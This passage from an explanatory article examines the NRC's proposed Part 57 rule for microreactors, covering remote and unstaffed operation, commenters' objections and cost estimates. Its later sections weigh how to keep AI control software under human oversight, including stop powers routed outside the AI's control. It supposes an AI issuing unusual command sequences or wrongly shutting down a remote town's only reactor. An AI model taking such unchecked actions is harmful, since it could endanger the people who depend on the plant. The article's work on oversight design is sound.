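| **Who approves emergency departures** | A senior operator | A generally licensed operator | A generally licensed operator |
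| **Staffing** | Minimum numbers in the regulation | A plan that the NRC approves | A plan that the NRC approves |

The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation among the rule's main features. Applicants would have to cover them in their safety analysis. The proposal also provides for plants with no staff on site, whose owners would have to check more highly enriched fuel at least every six months instead of every year. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. In *Part 57*, the nuclear blogger Jack Devanney points out that a plant could in theory have no staff on site.

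Even then, people would still need to be able to shut the reactor down by hand immediately, and only they could approve an emergency departure. An operator hundreds of miles away could shut it down only while the communications link worked.

The NRC would also rely on targeted inspections instead of stationing its own inspectors at these plants. If a plant also had no staff, nobody would be there to report a problem, as somebody did at Peach Bottom, so the agency would depend much more on the data the plant transmits.

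### What commenters said about Part 57

Supporters think the older rules are too burdensome for small reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that applying rules designed for large plants may add cost and delay without a matching gain in safety, and points to decades of experience with university and research reactors. The institute also warns that whether the new rule works will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation. Connecticut's environment department, DEEP, generally supported the framework. Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, told Canary Media that microreactors have "a much lower risk profile for the public" (*Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*).

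The NRC expects the rule to save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), a summary of a public meeting in May, records a question about the agency's finding that 90% of the savings come from its changes to quality assurance. If that figure is right, the NRC could keep stricter operator rules and still achieve most of the savings, although those rules would matter more to a developer whose business depends on unstaffed reactors.

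In *Comments of Attorneys General of New Mexico, California, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia call many of the reactor designs "largely untested and experimental". They object that each company could choose its own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programme, which would leave outsiders with few objective benchmarks. They argue that the NRC should slow down if it can't yet specify what each type of reactor needs to run safely.

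At the May meeting, one participant asked how the NRC would respond to its advisory committee on reactor safeguards, which was concerned that the rule was too broad. Another asked whether cybersecurity protections would remain. The proposal requires a cybersecurity programme but would base it on the possible consequences of an attack, so a plant where an attack would do less harm could presumably have lighter protection. The level of protection matters more for a remotely operated reactor because an intruder could use the same link as the operator.

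The NRC does not appear to have published a final version of Part 57 yet. The president's order set a deadline of 23 November 2026. In late October, Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations since the order, which implies that the NRC had not adopted Part 57 by then.

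### Will the rules change for existing plants?

Parts 53 and 57 are for new reactors, but in September 2026 the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul that would cover existing ones. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) lists ten changes, one of which would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) shows that this rulemaking revises Part 55, which covers operators' licences. A list from the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) indicates that the NRC also planned to amend Part 50, which restricts who may operate the controls.

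The overhaul would therefore change some operator rules at existing plants. As summarised, the changes affect how people get licences, and none of the ten items mentions remote operation or letting software replace an operator. Public comments were due by 9 November, according to PRIA's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. Existing plants must follow the current rules until the NRC adopts new ones.

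### Does a safe design justify trusting the software?

The NRC's case for relaxing its operator rules is based on the reactor's physics. If the fuel can't get hot enough to release much radiation even when everyone walks away, the operator's training and alertness matter less. The case also doesn't depend on any judgment about the software.

The attorneys general are right that this is only as good as the analysis of the design. Part 57 partly addresses this concern by letting a company assume a severe accident, called a "maximum hypothetical accident", and calculate the radiation dose, so it does not have to show that the accident is unlikely. The company still has to know how the fuel and its container would behave in such an accident, and for a new design there may be little operating experience to confirm this.

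A bigger gap appears when AI controls the plant, because a wrong action may endanger a reactor that would stay safe if nobody acted. Part 57 classifies a plant as operator-independent if it requires no human action to stay below the dose limit, but the classification doesn't depend on whether a wrong action could push it above the limit. The NRC does account for wrong actions in its proposed rule on designing operators' workstations, which also applies wherever a "credible operator or maintenance error" could cause a dose above the limit.

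Even that test may be too narrow for AI. Analysts usually consider mistakes a person might make, such as opening the wrong valve. An AI system with access to many controls could send hundreds of commands in an unusual order, and an attacker who took it over would look for the worst combination. Before allowing such a system to run a reactor alone, a regulator should ask the company to show that no sequence of commands it can send would exceed the limit.

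If the company can show this, for example because a mechanical stop prevents the control rods from moving too far or too fast, nobody has to trust the AI system's judgment about radiation. The system might still run the plant badly and lose money. If the company can't show it, safety depends partly on the software's decisions, so the regulator has to test the software too.

Load following under Part 53 can depend on software in this way. Paragraph (f) applies to both classes of plant, including those that need people to limit an accident. To justify an automated safeguard at such a plant, the company has to show that the control system will block dangerous demands, because it cannot argue that the reactor is safe whatever happens. An engineer can test a system that blocks any increase above a fixed temperature much like a relay. It is much harder to show that a learned system that combines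 dozens of readings will block dangerous demands. The plant would still have its automatic shutdown system and licensed staff, so a bad decision would not necessarily cause an accident.

The dose limit also covers only harm from radiation. The NRC expects microreactors to supply remote communities and military bases, where there may be no other source of power. If an AI system wrongly shut down an Arctic town's only reactor in winter, the shutdown would expose nobody to radiation, but people could freeze. If 50 identical reactors ran the same software, one error could shut them all down at once.

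The NRC has good reason to keep people in charge of emergency departures, since it "cannot predict every possible scenario". It does not expect generally licensed operators to have any role in normal safety functions, but would still let them approve a departure if something unforeseen happens. The same reasoning applies to AI systems in other infrastructure, because limits set in advance cover only the dangers somebody thought of.

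But these operators might be poorly prepared for the job. According to the proposal, very long periods may pass before anyone has to work the controls by hand. Someone who watches 50 reactors from an office would then have to make a very hard decision after years without operating one. To keep operators prepared, the company would have to make them rehearse emergencies that its safety analysis treats as almost impossible, and it may see little reason to pay for that.

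### When other kinds of control protect people better

Approving a rule in advance is better than approving each action when harm would come faster than a person could respond. It is safe only if an engineer can state the rule precisely enough to test it and the software can't change the limits. A relay meets all three conditions. An AI system that invents its own plan for rerouting power after a line fails meets only the condition about speed. A grid company could reduce the risk by letting the system choose only from actions that engineers have already studied. Some grids already work this way without AI, using automatic schemes that disconnect a particular power station when a particular line is lost.

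**Supervision** suits a stream of small, reversible actions, such as adjusting the pressure in a gas network. An engineer would learn little from reading each adjustment but could spot a dangerous trend on a graph of the pressure. The supervisor must have the means to act, and enough time to notice the trend, decide and act before it does harm. The gas controller in the Merrimack Valley accident lacked the means to act.

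**A power to stop the system** protects people only if stopping is safe. Shutting down a reactor that cools itself is safe as far as radiation is concerned, but switching off an AI system that balances supply and demand on a grid may not be, because it could cause the blackout the operator wants to prevent. Staff or simpler equipment must be able to take over, and Montana's original bill would have made companies test this ability every year. The stop signal also has to reach the equipment by a route that the AI system does not control.

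Requiring human approval for each action is still the better safeguard when the actions are rare, slow and hard to undo. A microreactor could shut itself down in a second without approval, but need a licensed person's approval to restart after an unexplained shutdown. The wait might leave the Arctic town cold for several hours while an operator studied the data, so the town would also need a backup generator.
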